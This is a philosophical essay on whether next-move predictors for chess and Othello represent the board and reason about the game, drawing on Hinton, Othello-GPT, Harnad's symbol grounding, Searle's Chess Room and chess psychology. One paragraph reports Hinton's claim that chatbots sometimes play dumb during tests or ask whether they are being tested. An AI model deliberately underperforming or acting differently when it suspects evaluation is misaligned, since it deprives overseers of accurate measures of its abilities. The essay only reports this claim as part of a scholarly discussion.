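Family trees are not chess games, so we still need a reason to think that a board would help a next-move predictor as generation and branch helped Hinton's network. Compare two ways of starting a game, written in ordinary chess notation:

1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6

1.Nf3 Nc6 2.e4 e5

In the first, both players move a pawn and then a knight. In the second, they move the knights first. The two records in UCI notation differ at every one of their eight tokens, yet they lead to the same arrangement of pieces with White to move. Every continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. (The number of moves since the last pawn move or capture does differ, but that matters only for claiming a draw.)

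A predictor that stored histories would have to learn separately what can follow each record. A network that turned both records into the same internal pattern could learn this once. Training it on a game in which White played Bb5 after the first record would also change its prediction after the second. The chimpanzee and gorilla effect is similar, but there the patterns overlap rather than being identical.

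The saving grows quickly. Suppose each player spends the first six moves advancing every pawn except the two centre pawns by one square. White can make these moves in 720 different orders, and so can Black. That makes 518,400 possible records, all of which lead to the same position.

With a board, the task divides into two smaller ones. Write s for the position and m for a move:

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, m_t)

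p(m_{t+1} | m_1 … m_t) = g(s_t)

The function f updates the position after each move, and g gives the probability of each next move from that position. A network that learned both could handle games it had never seen, because f and g don't depend on how the position arose. Distributed representations further reduce how much the network has to learn. If two boards differ only in a black pawn on a6, the network can represent them with nearly the same pattern of activation, and most of its predictions for White can be nearly the same too.

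An internal model of the board reduces what the weights have to encode. A transformer can consult the whole record during a forward pass, so it doesn't need a compact summary just to remember the game. The argument is also cleaner for random legal games, where the next move depends only on the position, than for human ones. Players who begin with 1.Nf3 may have different habits from players who begin with 1.e4, so even a perfect predictor of human games might give slightly different probabilities after our two records. It would need some information about the players as well as the board.

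There is good reason to expect something like a board in a network that predicts well across a very wide range of games. There are far too many histories to store, and a position compactly summarizes what the histories leading to it have in common for the rest of the game. This is an inference to the best explanation, which is weaker than a proof. Researchers have since devised formal tests of whether a network treats histories that lead to the same position as equivalent.

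### What Hinton and Ng conclude

Hinton regards today's language models as much larger descendants of the family-tree network. The lecture slides connect the two by comparing feature-based networks with an older method, which predicted words by counting how often each one followed the previous two. Seeing "the cat got squashed in the garden on friday" does not help that method predict "the dog got flattened in the yard on monday". A network that represents words by features can use the similarity between cat and dog or between garden and yard. In R&D World, Hinton says he introduced his 1985 model "as a theory of how people learn what words mean". He adds that large models predict the next word from features of the words before it, and so are "not just autocomplete". In a talk quoted by Stellar Moments, he says that AIs "don't actually store sentences" but generate them from features and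 interactions.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online courses on machine learning, holds a similar view more cautiously. In a letter to readers titled *Does AI Understand the World?*, Ng writes that the question is philosophical because there is no widely accepted scientific test of understanding. He is still comfortable saying that language models understand the world "to some extent", and reports that he and Hinton agreed on this in conversation. His main evidence is Othello-GPT, which he calls "a compelling demonstration" that such models build world models. He has "little doubt" that models trained on human text build them too.

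That last step is a large one, because no text determines the state of the world the way a record of an Othello game completely determines the position on a board of only 64 squares. Texts also often contradict one another. Ng offers some separate evidence about language models, such as the fact that a model trained to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages. But the Othello result alone supports claims about other games more than claims about the world.

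Hinton's own claims have become stronger. In June 2025, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*, he argued that large language models understand language and don't merely regurgitate it. In a June 2026 interview described in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, he said, "I believe they're already conscious." His reasons were that chatbots sometimes play dumb during tests or ask whether someone is testing them, and that researchers describe these models as "aware". The article calls Hinton an outlier and reports the critics' reply that a model can recognise a test without experiencing anything. This dispute doesn't affect whether a model can represent a game, since a network could represent a chessboard without being conscious.

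Hinton also said in the interview that it is absurd to suppose a system could answer any question correctly without understanding it. Block's lookup machine is a counterexample in principle, but nobody could build one. Hinton's claim is more plausible for systems that could exist, which have to generalise because they cannot store everything. In 1986 he was more careful with the word "understand". He suggested describing a unit by the set of people for whom it is active, rather than saying it means "old", to avoid "awkward questions" about whether the network really understands what old means.

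### Where the argument can fail

Hinton's two training runs show a weakness in the argument, because perfect performance in training did not determine what a network would do elsewhere. Both networks had the same design and got all 100 training facts right. They differed only in their random starting weights, yet one answered all the test questions correctly and the other missed one.

The same is true of move prediction, because the expected loss is an average over the kinds of games in the training data. If a model's average loss per move is only 0.01 above the lowest possible value, at most 1% of positions, weighted by how often they occur, can have an excess loss of 1 or more. But that 1% could include nearly every position of some unusual kind. Positions that never occur in the data don't affect the loss at all. For example, if every pawn that promotes in the training games becomes a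 queen, a function that handles other promotions correctly has the same loss as one that treats every promoted piece as a queen.

To rule out the second function, we would need some reason to think that training favours the first, such as a preference for simpler functions. In a 1986 paper, Hinton acknowledged that he knew of no general theory of how a network should generalise from examples, and could only show that his procedure gave sensible results in particular domains. In notes on the paper, the entrepreneur João Batalha adds that later theory can guarantee good generalisation under stated assumptions, but there is still no formula that works without assumptions.

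A network may also fail to learn a representation that would help it. The six-unit bottleneck did not force Hinton's network to discover generations and branches. Five on-off units can produce 32 patterns, enough to give each of the 24 people an arbitrary code. The network also had 576 connections to fit 100 facts. Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to interpret. The features he found may have depended partly on this preference for small weights, and not only on the pressure to predict.

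Gradient descent also does not always find the best solution. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, which reports the same family-tree experiment, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) note that it can get stuck at weights that no small change will improve, though in their experience its solution was very rarely much worse than the best one. The learning method matters too. Hinton's original network generalised poorly when many facts were missing from its training. In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton later introduced a method that generalised better on a family-relations task than any previously published one. The original network would have benefited just as much from representing the family's structure.

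A network can predict well with only part of a model. According to a passage on speech recognition in the lecture slides, "words can be predicted quite well without full understanding". The family-tree network did not encode the sex of the first person because the answers never depended on it. Similarly, counting the moves since the last capture or pawn move would do little to improve a chess predictor's accuracy, because the count doesn't affect which moves are legal. The predictor may also represent common features of a position accurately and rare ones badly, because errors on rare features add little to its average loss.

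## The objection that the move symbols mean nothing to the model

Even if a next-move predictor represented the whole board, including the rare features that hardly affect its loss, some philosophers would still say that it doesn't understand chess, because the symbols it handles mean nothing to it. A chess player reads f1b5 as a bishop moving from f1 to b5, but on this view the network processes f1 and b5 as vocabulary items without understanding that they stand for squares.

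### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this objection its best-known form in 1990 and called it the symbol grounding problem. His example was someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where looking up characters just leads to more characters. Harnad thought this might be possible for someone learning Chinese as a second language. Cryptologists do something similar with ancient languages, drawing on a language they already know and their experience of the world. But a person with no first language couldn't learn what the characters mean, even by studying all of Chinese literature.

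The characters in the dictionary do mean something to people who read Chinese. Harnad called this kind of meaning parasitic, because it depends on the meanings in the readers' heads. He wanted to know how a symbol could have intrinsic meaning, which belongs to the system using it and needs no outside interpreter.

His remedy starts with iconic representations, which are internal copies of what reaches the sense organs, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. By comparing these copies, we can tell two horses apart or judge how alike they are. We can't yet tell which things are horses, because there are too many copies and they shade into one another. For that we need a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things we might confuse with them. The word "horse" names the category that these features pick out. Once enough words are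 connected to the senses in this way, we can use them to define others. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, could identify a zebra on first seeing one.

In Harnad's scheme, neural networks would learn which features of the sensory input go with which name, and a symbol system would then combine the names. He listed freedom from the grounding problem among the strengths of neural networks, as long as they weren't meant to be symbol systems. This exemption probably doesn't cover a next-move predictor, because its input is a list of tokens and never an image of a board, so it doesn't learn to connect names to sensory input.

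### A verbal test and a robotic one

Harnad applied the argument to chatbots in a dialogue with GPT-4. *Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) says that ChatGPT does not understand, but also that nobody understands how it can do what it does. His "hunches" include that language itself may contain regularities that help a model once it learns from enough text, and that networks may develop something like categorical perception, the human tendency to see sharper differences between categories than within them. He therefore treats the success of language models as a surprise that needs explaining, but not as evidence of understanding.

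The paper distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. To pass T2, the original version, a machine must be indistinguishable from a person in written conversation. To pass T3, it must also deal with things in the world as a person does, and its words must be connected to those abilities. ChatGPT is at most a candidate for T2. Harnad thinks it also lacks the feeling of understanding a sentence. He admits that even building a robot that passed T3 would not explain this feeling.

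Harnad's examples are about words, but chess has a close parallel. Correspondence chess resembles T2 because the players exchange only written moves. In a chess version of T3, a robot at a table would have to recognise the bishops in an unfamiliar set and pick one up. A next-move predictor might do well at correspondence chess but couldn't attempt the chess version of T3. Few people think that correspondence players are playing a lesser game, although those players could also sit down at a board.

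### Searle's Chess Room

Harnad's problem grew out of the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese follows instructions for manipulating Chinese characters, and his replies seem fluent to the Chinese speakers outside. Searle published a chess version in April 1999, when he reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books. He was arguing about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov.

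In Searle's Chess Room, a man who doesn't know how to play chess receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a chessboard. He looks up in a book what to do and passes more symbols out. If the book is good enough, he wins. The people outside think he is a strong player, but he understands nothing about chess. Searle concludes that if running the program doesn't give the man an understanding of chess, running it doesn't by itself give any computer that understanding either.

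Searle doesn't deny that Deep Blue's symbols matched real positions, or that it could examine 200 million positions per second. He says the match existed only for the programmers, and that the computer had no knowledge of what the symbols stood for, which might as well have been baseball plays or dance steps.

Searle argued that his Chinese room objection also applies to neural networks, because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can. So the man in the room could run a next-move predictor by hand. A network of Othello-GPT's size needs roughly 25 million multiplications per token, which would take him about eight years at one every ten seconds without sleep. He would then have a probability for every move in Othello without knowing that a game was involved.

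Kurzweil answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books with what philosophers call the systems reply. He argued that the man is only the central processing unit, a small part of the system, and that the understanding is spread over the whole program and the billions of notes the man would have to make while following it. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," Kurzweil wrote. Searle replied that the man doesn't understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to what they mean, and that the whole computer has no way to do it either.

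Kurzweil is right that a system can have abilities that its parts lack, so we can't infer from the man's ignorance alone that the system is ignorant. But his reply doesn't show that the system understands anything. Harnad supports Searle by arguing that, because a program is the same program whatever runs it, Searle could in principle carry out all of it himself. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This argument wouldn't work against a T3 robot, because its sensors and limbs are not just a program that somebody else could run.

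For a game, we can ask whether the man's notes contain the current state of the board, which is a narrower question than whether the room understands. Suppose a researcher collected the notes and trained a probe on them. If the probe could recover which disc stood on every square, the notes would contain an up-to-date Othello board that the man knew nothing about. Searle could still say that this board meant nothing to anyone in the room, but we couldn't have used the man's ignorance to tell whether the board was there.

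### What a chess piece refers to

Before deciding that a move token lacks grounding, we need to know what it would have to be connected to. The answer is easy for "apple", which Harnad says in a 2023 blog post, *Vector Grounding?*, is directly grounded for him if he can recognise and manipulate apples. Not every word has to be grounded directly, because he and his colleagues found that about 1,000 grounded words would be enough to define all the others in a dictionary.

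It is much less clear what in the world "f1" has to be attached to. The philosopher John Haugeland (1981) explains why in *Semantic engines*. He describes formal systems as self-contained games in which players manipulate tokens according to rules. The weather and the economy make no difference to such a game, and neither do the colour, weight or price of the pieces. You could play peg solitaire with marbles instead of pegs. The pawns in a fancy chess set may all be different figurines, but they are all pawns because the rules allow them the same moves.

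Two games can look completely different and still be the same game. Haugeland describes a game in which the player moves numbered dominoes between two baskets, three at a time. This game is peg solitaire in another form. Each position in one game matches a position in the other, the starting positions match, and each move between two positions in one game matches a move between the corresponding positions in the other.

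Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point in 1929, in a remark quoted by Gustafsson (2014). He said that we can't tell which pieces of wood are pawns by looking at them, because a pawn is "the sum of rules for its moves". He added that a square is a piece too, which suits UCI notation well because its moves consist of the names of squares. Haugeland (2013) describes the king as a role within many connected norms. For example, it starts on a certain square, its owner must protect it when it is attacked, and it can't cross a threatened square.

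If this is right, the model isn't missing a sensory referent for chess tokens, because they have none. A complete statement of the rules fully defines a bishop, whereas a definition of an apple leaves out the apple itself. The Open University's *Interpreted automatic formal systems* makes the same distinction between interpreted systems, whose tokens stand for things in the outside world, and chess, whose tokens have no meaning outside the rules. Haugeland says that games, considered only as formal systems, are "equally meaningless". His account therefore suggests that a player doesn't need the tokens to have any meaning beyond the rules.

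In Othello, for example, rotating the board 180 degrees moves C4 to where F5 was. The starting position stays the same, and every legal game becomes another legal game. Random legal games therefore contain no clue to which way round the board is. A network trained on them couldn't learn which physical corner is A1, but it doesn't need to, because the rotated game is still Othello.

A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller shows how games differ from ordinary talk. In the version retold in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025), two people stranded on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus listens in, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually cuts the cable and starts answering. It has never come across a coconut, so it cannot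 connect the signal "coconut" with one. If the islanders had only ever played chess over the cable, an octopus that had worked out all the rules would lack the wooden pieces, but people can also play chess without them, as they do when playing blindfold.

Harnad himself says in his dialogue that the grounding problem applies only to content words such as "cat", which have referents. Function words such as "if", he says, have only uses, which formal rules can describe. He doesn't apply this distinction to chess, but a move token looks more like "if" than like "cat", because the rules fully determine its use.

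Extending the argument from "if" to chess moves calls for caution, because people can point to the square f1 on a real board, which nobody can do with "if". Harnad himself, in 1990, listed chess moves alongside sentences and mathematical formulas as things that we know at first hand to have meaning. The extension also helps only a network that has learned the rules. A network that has learned only which token tends to follow which doesn't have the rule-governed use either. So under the reply from formal games, whether a move is grounded depends largely on whether the network has a model of the game.

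### Holding oneself to the rules

Haugeland later argued that making the right moves is not enough for playing chess. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, an essay by the philosopher Henry Jackman, examines the argument as it appears in Haugeland's book *Having Thought*. On Haugeland's account, a chess player needs everyday skills, such as recognising the pieces and seeing that a king is in check. The player must also be able to tell whether what happens on the board follows the rules, and must insist that it does.

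This insistence makes it possible to discover a mistake. Say you see a rook on a1 and, a moment later, the same piece on b2. Rooks don't move diagonally, so something has gone wrong. Perhaps the piece is really a bishop, or you misread the square, or your opponent is cheating. If you were willing to drop the rule whenever an observation conflicted with it, you could never reach any of these conclusions. Haugeland says that players need "a resolve not to stand for it" when the pieces don't behave as the rules require. They find out what went wrong and fix it, or they give up the game.

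Next-token prediction doesn't train this kind of commitment to the rules. If rooks occasionally moved diagonally in some of the training games, a committed player would call those moves illegal, but the ideal predictor would assign them probability according to how often they occurred. Harnad, following Wittgenstein, drew a related distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it, as a thermostat does.

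A network might still learn to treat an illegal move as a slip if that helped it predict what comes next. For example, when someone writes down a move incorrectly, the later moves in the record make sense only from the actual position in the game. But the network would then be predicting what follows an error, which is different from rejecting the error.

Jackman thinks Haugeland makes the rules too hard to break. If they define what the pieces are, then strictly speaking nobody can make an illegal move in chess. If the norms of rationality define beliefs in the same way, then people with inconsistent beliefs don't really have beliefs, which can't be right. Jackman finds the account more plausible for actual games than for the rest of the world, so the criticism does little to weaken it for chess. It is reasonable to say that someone who doesn't care whether the moves are legal isn't playing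 chess. It is less obvious that working out what follows from a position takes the same commitment, since a simple program with no commitments can correctly list the legal moves in any position.

### Meaning from a training history

Some philosophers think a network's internal states can be about the world even if the network has no senses. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) accept that Harnad's problem carries over to language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of traditional symbols. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding", including links between words and sensory representations and links between words and other words. They think the one that matters is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents.

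The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. For a chess network, this would mean that a pattern of activity carries the information that there is a bishop on b5, and that training kept the pattern because this information improved the predictions.

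For chatbots, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which people rate answers partly for accuracy. This favours internal states that track the facts. A next-move predictor has no such stage, so the argument for it depends on prediction alone. They are more tentative about that argument, but in a post on the Brains Blog they say it is most plausible in formally constrained domains, such as board games. Unlike general text, a game has a fixed set of pieces and positions and exact rules about what is legal. Their main example is Othello-GPT, and Yuan and Søgaard have reported what they call "unsupervised grounding" in other Othello models.

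Harnad was not persuaded. In *Vector Grounding?* he replies that vectors are symbols like any others in mathematics, and that a word is grounded by the capacity to recognise and handle its referent. He would presumably say the same about an internal chessboard. Yet his demand seems easier to meet in chess than elsewhere. A player in a correspondence game moves the bishop just by sending f1b5, even if nobody has a wooden bishop, whereas handling an apple takes more than writing "apple".

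Other critics ask what this kind of grounding achieves. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the grounding problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have contentful states without understanding anything, so *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from referential grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller are also tuned to guide successful behaviour.

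These critics are right that the standard is undemanding, but it is still useful here because a state that has the function of tracking the board can be wrong about the board. If a network predicts an illegal move because it represents a bishop on the wrong square, we can call that an error about the game without claiming that the network understands chess.

### When a matching structure represents the board

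Williams approaches the same problem through structural correspondence, in which relations between a system's internal states match relations between things outside it. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places are strongly connected. A network's activations might correspond to a chessboard in a similar way, with similar activation patterns for neighbouring squares.

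Such a match proves very little on its own, because structures often match. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Williams says a correspondence counts as representation only if the system exploits it. Later processing has to be sensitive to the internal structure, and the system's success has to depend on how well that structure matches its target.

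What counts as success depends on how the system was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about the likely next word, which is all that pure prediction rewards. Williams notes that representing the facts could still help a model predict. A model imitating someone who is bad at geography might start from the true capitals and then adjust its answer. Likewise, knowing where the pieces are helps a model predict a beginner's blunder.

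Activations that seem to match the world may really match the statistics of the text, which resemble the world because people wrote about it. This explanation is hard to rule out, but it can be tested in chess where players' habits differ from the geometry of the board. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6, White's bishop can go to b5 or a6, which are next to each other on the same diagonal. Players often choose b5 and hardly ever a6, where a pawn would take the bishop. The model's activations would place these squares close together if they reflected the board, but might not if they reflected how often each move is played.

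Williams proposes an experiment to decide between such explanations. Researchers would edit the activations to match the real structure more closely, then to match the statistics more closely, and see which edit improved the model's performance more. For a pure predictor, performance would mean giving higher probability to likely tokens.

The closest case Williams discusses is a 2023 study of geography by Chen and colleagues. They pushed the activations of two language models away from a city's correct coordinates, and the models got much worse at naming its country. Pushing the activations towards the correct coordinates helped only a little. Williams finds the result suggestive, but the researchers scored the answers against the facts instead of the likely text, and they didn't test a rival structure. He concludes only that models trained solely on text could plausibly represent things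 in the world.

### Could a system reason with symbols that mean nothing to it?

Searle's argument did not depend on how well Deep Blue played or whether it kept track of the board. The programmers had given it symbols for every position, and it could search twelve levels deep, or as many as forty moves ahead in some positions. Searle would say the same about a program that never lost. The legality and quality of a model's moves are therefore not evidence for or against his objection, which could be true even of a next-move predictor that tracked the board perfectly.

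The argument that the model doesn't reason about the game because the symbols mean nothing to it also depends on the premise that a system can reason about something only if its symbols mean something to it. Searle accepts a premise of this kind. He asks what Deep Blue was supposed to be thinking about and answers, "Certainly not about chess".

Formal logic gives a reason to doubt this objection. From "all P are Q" and "a is P", a computer can derive "a is Q" using only the shapes of the formulas, and the conclusion follows whatever P and Q mean. Haugeland treats logic and chess alike for this reason. In the same essay, he says we have to mention a chess machine's "internal reasoning processes" to explain how it plays, though he admits that his sketch may have been "a bit swift". Searle could reply that the computer only simulates reasoning, but then the dispute is about how to use the word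 "reasoning", and the meaninglessness of the symbols doesn't settle it.

A thought experiment from Coelho Mollo and Millière also helps separate the question of meaning from the question of reasoning. They imagine an untrained language model that, by coincidence, has the same weights as a trained one. On their account, its internal states represent nothing, because no history of selection gave them a function. An accidental twin of Othello-GPT would have the same activations as the original, choose the same moves and respond in the same way to every intervention. If reasoning depends on how a system gets from a position to a move, then either both networks reason or neither does, even though, on their account, only the original has states about Othello.

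In 1990, Harnad limited the symbol grounding problem to theories of the mind and did not extend it to AI in general. He saw no reason to demand intrinsic meaning from a machine if symbols alone are enough for the performance we want. People who use the objection to deny that a chess network reasons therefore have to defend the premise that reasoning requires such meaning, and they can't do that by pointing to the network's mistakes.

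## What would count as reasoning about a game

Anyone who denies that a network reasons about chess needs a standard for reasoning, and it should be one that people meet. Psychologists have studied chess players since the 1890s and have found that strong players differ from weak ones more in what they notice than in how much they calculate.

### How masters choose a move

In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot (1978) describes experiments he ran between 1938 and 1943. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to choose a move as though they were in a tournament, while thinking aloud. Two world champions, Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, took part. The masters did better than weaker players, as de Groot expected, but contrary to his expectations they didn't calculate deeper.

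Chess masters examined about as many possibilities as weaker players, or perhaps fewer, according to Chase and Simon's summary in *Perception in Chess* (1973). The masters were good at coming up with the right moves to examine, while weaker players spent a lot of time on the consequences of bad ones. This evidence is limited because thinking aloud captures only what players notice and have time to say, and because the samples were small. In one position, de Groot compared the search statistics of just five grandmasters and five experts.

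A memory test showed a much larger difference. *A Chess-Position Memory Test (from Adriaan de Groot)* (2009) describes a version in which four players (Euwe, de Groot himself, an expert and an average player) looked briefly at a position with 22 pieces and tried to rebuild it about half a minute later. According to Chase and Simon, de Groot's masters and grandmasters typically put back 23 or 24 of 25 pieces after looking at a position for five seconds or less, and scores dropped sharply below master level.

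Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner, showing them each position for five seconds. In middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. As a control, Chase and Simon also used positions with the pieces on random squares. The master had no advantage on these, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master had recognised arrangements that come up in real games, rather than simply having a better memory.

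The players put pieces down in quick bursts separated by pauses of more than two seconds. Pieces within a burst were usually related, such as by defending each other. Chase and Simon called these groups chunks. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar types: chains of pawns, the pieces around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

Stronger chess players recall even random positions slightly better than weaker players do. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more than the weakest in all but Chase and Simon's experiment. The advantage is about one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with five in positions from games. Gobet and Simon think it arises because a few familiar chunks appear on a random board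 by chance, and masters know more chunks. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found a similar advantage for experts in other fields.

*Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* puts the number of chunks in a master's memory at about 50,000. It also reports that players remember mirror images of positions less well, which implies that each chunk is tied to particular squares. Masters therefore seem to rely on tens of thousands of local patterns, more than the thousands that critics suspect next-move predictors of using.

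### Recognition and calculation

Chase and Simon thought that practice replaces slow deduction with "fast, unconscious perceptual processing", so a master who claims to "see" the right move is describing the experience accurately. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart went further in 1986. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) describes their theory as holding that experts rarely deliberate over ordinary tasks and grasp a situation as a whole, without first picking out its parts.

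Chassy and colleagues tested 63 players, from candidate masters to a player rated above 2800. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then judged who stood better, and by how much, on a seven-point scale. The researchers compared the answers with an engine's. Skill accounted for 44% of the variation in the players' errors, so strong players do understand a lot about a position within seconds. But players also made larger errors when there were more pieces on the board. Chassy and colleagues count this against the Dreyfus brothers, because extra pieces shouldn't matter to someone who takes in the whole position at once. It fits better with the view that players build up their judgement from chunks. (Two of the researchers, Chassy and Gobet, had proposed a theory of that kind.)

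Fast play also predicts slow play very well. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, compared players' ratings with their results in blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in ratings (a correlation of 0.9), although the players had less than 5% of the normal time. This correlation may partly reflect skill at fast calculation, rather than recognition alone. A 40-move blitz game leaves seven or eight seconds for each move, and *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) argues that players can calculate in that time and that stronger players do it more accurately.

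The evidence on whether slow thought improves experts' moves is mixed. In a 1988 experiment that Chassy and colleagues cite, masters played about as well at roughly five seconds per move as at the normal two minutes, while weaker players played worse. In 2012, however, Moxley and colleagues gave players five minutes per position and compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. In complex positions, the final move tended to be better than the first for players at every level. The quality of the first move accounted for 7.8% of the variation in skill, and the quality of the final move accounted for 15.2%. Both figures are low, and even the first move may have involved some calculation, since players often spend a couple of minutes familiarizing themselves with the position before they propose a move.

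Good players are also better at judging when to think. NDpatzer, in *Science of Chess*, describes a 2025 study of more than 12 million online games by Russek and colleagues. For each position, the researchers measured how much better the engine Stockfish's top move was after a deep search than after a very shallow one. Players spent longer on positions where the deeper search made more difference. This relationship was barely present among players rated 1000 to 1200 and stronger among higher-rated players. The best players showed it even in games with one minute per side.

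### Does recognition disqualify a player?

Much of master play is pattern recognition, including nearly everything a master does in the first few seconds of looking at a position. A sceptic who says that a network doesn't reason about chess because it only recognises patterns must either deny that this part of master play is reasoning or say what else the network lacks.

Masters can stop and calculate when recognition isn't enough, and Moxley's results suggest that this matters. If this is why we say that masters reason about the game, then reasoning is an ability that a player needn't use on every move, and we would have to test whether a network has it too.

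Another answer is that masters acquired their patterns partly through years of slow thought, while the network only learned to predict moves. But Block didn't think the history of his lookup machine made any difference to whether it was intelligent, and anyone who agrees with him can't use the network's history to argue that it doesn't reason.

A better question for the sceptic is what the network recognises. A master recognises arrangements of pieces on a board, while a network might recognise only arrangements of tokens in a game record. That would be a real difference regardless of how fast either of them is. To find out which the network recognises, we have to know what information it contains, and a system can act on information that it does not store explicitly.

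### The program that brought its queen out early

Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program contained no statement that the queen should come out early. The habit emerged from processes that had nothing explicitly to do with it.

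Dennett considers it legitimate to describe a chess computer as having beliefs and intentions. Mind Hacks' *Dennett on chess and artificial intelligence* (2007) explains that he treats beliefs and intentions as part of a theory we use to understand how a system behaves. If it helps to say that the computer believes taking the queen will give it an advantage, then that is a good theory. He also does not think a program has to use the same mechanism as a person to genuinely play chess.

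The philosopher Robert Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agrees that the description is useful but wants to know where the information is. He suggests several ways in which a program could get the habit:

- **The order in which it considers moves.** The program looks at its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move. Its designer had later stages of the game in mind and made it favour aggressive moves. Few moves in the opening are aggressive enough, so the program keeps reaching the queen.
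- **The way its opponents play.** The program tries to control the centre, but not very well. Good opponents respond in similar ways, until only the queen can protect its knights.
- **An instruction that it carries out.** The program contains a rule for bringing the queen out early, but it never represents that rule to itself as something to reason about. It follows the rule much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it.

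The last of these differs from Dennett's original case because the programmer wrote the rule down. Cummins still denies that the program believes it should bring out its queen. For something to count as knowledge or belief, he says, the system must at least represent it and be able to use it as a premise in reasoning and assess it against evidence. The program may well meet these conditions for the position on the board, which it stores and updates after every move.

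In a next-move predictor, the weights are the closest thing to a chess program's code, and the activations are the closest thing to its stored position. A network could therefore represent a bishop on b5 in its activations while the rule that bishops move diagonally existed only in what its weights do. Failing to find a statement of that rule inside the network wouldn't show that it lacked competence, since people can know their grammar without being able to state it. But the weights stay fixed during a game while the position changes with every move, so if the network uses the position to choose a move, information about the position has to appear in the activations.

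Cummins's example about the opponents is more worrying for anyone who wants to credit a network with competence. He compares it to giving directions that use parked cars as landmarks. The directions work on most evenings because the neighbours usually park in the same places, but they lead to the wrong place when the neighbours park elsewhere. A network's legal moves might similarly depend on the people in its test games playing normal chess.

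### Four criteria

These studies and examples suggest four things that we might ask of a system before saying that it reasons about a game:

1. It represents the state of the game.
2. Its choice of move depends causally on that representation.
3. It considers the consequences of alternative moves.
4. Its capacity carries over to positions unlike those it learned from.

Marcus demands a representation of the game's state, and he complains that language models have no stable, up-to-date model of the board. Researchers can test for this representation with a probe, but they need a good baseline. De Groot found that people could get more than 44% of a position right just by setting up the average position from master games. A probe could also do fairly well by learning where pieces usually stand, so its score is better evidence of a board representation when the positions are unusual.

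The representation can be incomplete. Like a blindfold player, a next-move predictor receives only the moves. The psychologist Alfred Binet studied blindfold players in the 1890s and, according to de Groot, concluded that they generally have only a rough image of the position and keep reconstructing the details. They knew that a piece was a knight, for example, without picturing its colour or shape. A network that can work out what is on a square when needed would meet the same standard.

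Block and Williams would insist that a system's moves causally depend on its representation of the board, since Block cares about the process behind the behaviour and Williams requires a system to exploit its representations. In Block's example, Jones copies moves between two grandmasters, and he could follow both games perfectly without using the positions to choose a move. Intervening on a network's activations gives the most direct evidence of this dependence. Psychologists can't edit a master's memory of the board in this way, so the recall experiments show that strong players encode positions well but not that their moves depend on that encoding.

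People who think of chess as calculation will expect a reasoning system to consider the consequences of its moves, which is close to what Hinton called rational inference. Good evidence would be that the network represents a later move or position, and that editing this representation changes the move it chooses. If a model writes out its reasoning, researchers could alter a line of play in the text and see whether the move changes. The pattern that Russek and colleagues found in people is harder to look for in a plain next-move predictor, because the predictor uses the same number of layers for an obvious recapture as for a difficult sacrifice.

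How much calculation we can reasonably expect also depends on the task. In chess, even finding a legal move takes a little calculation, because a player has to check that the move won't expose the king to capture. But for a version of Othello-GPT trained on random games, comparing the consequences of legal moves wouldn't improve its predictions, since every legal move was equally likely in its training data. If it doesn't compare them, we can't infer anything about whether it could have learned to.

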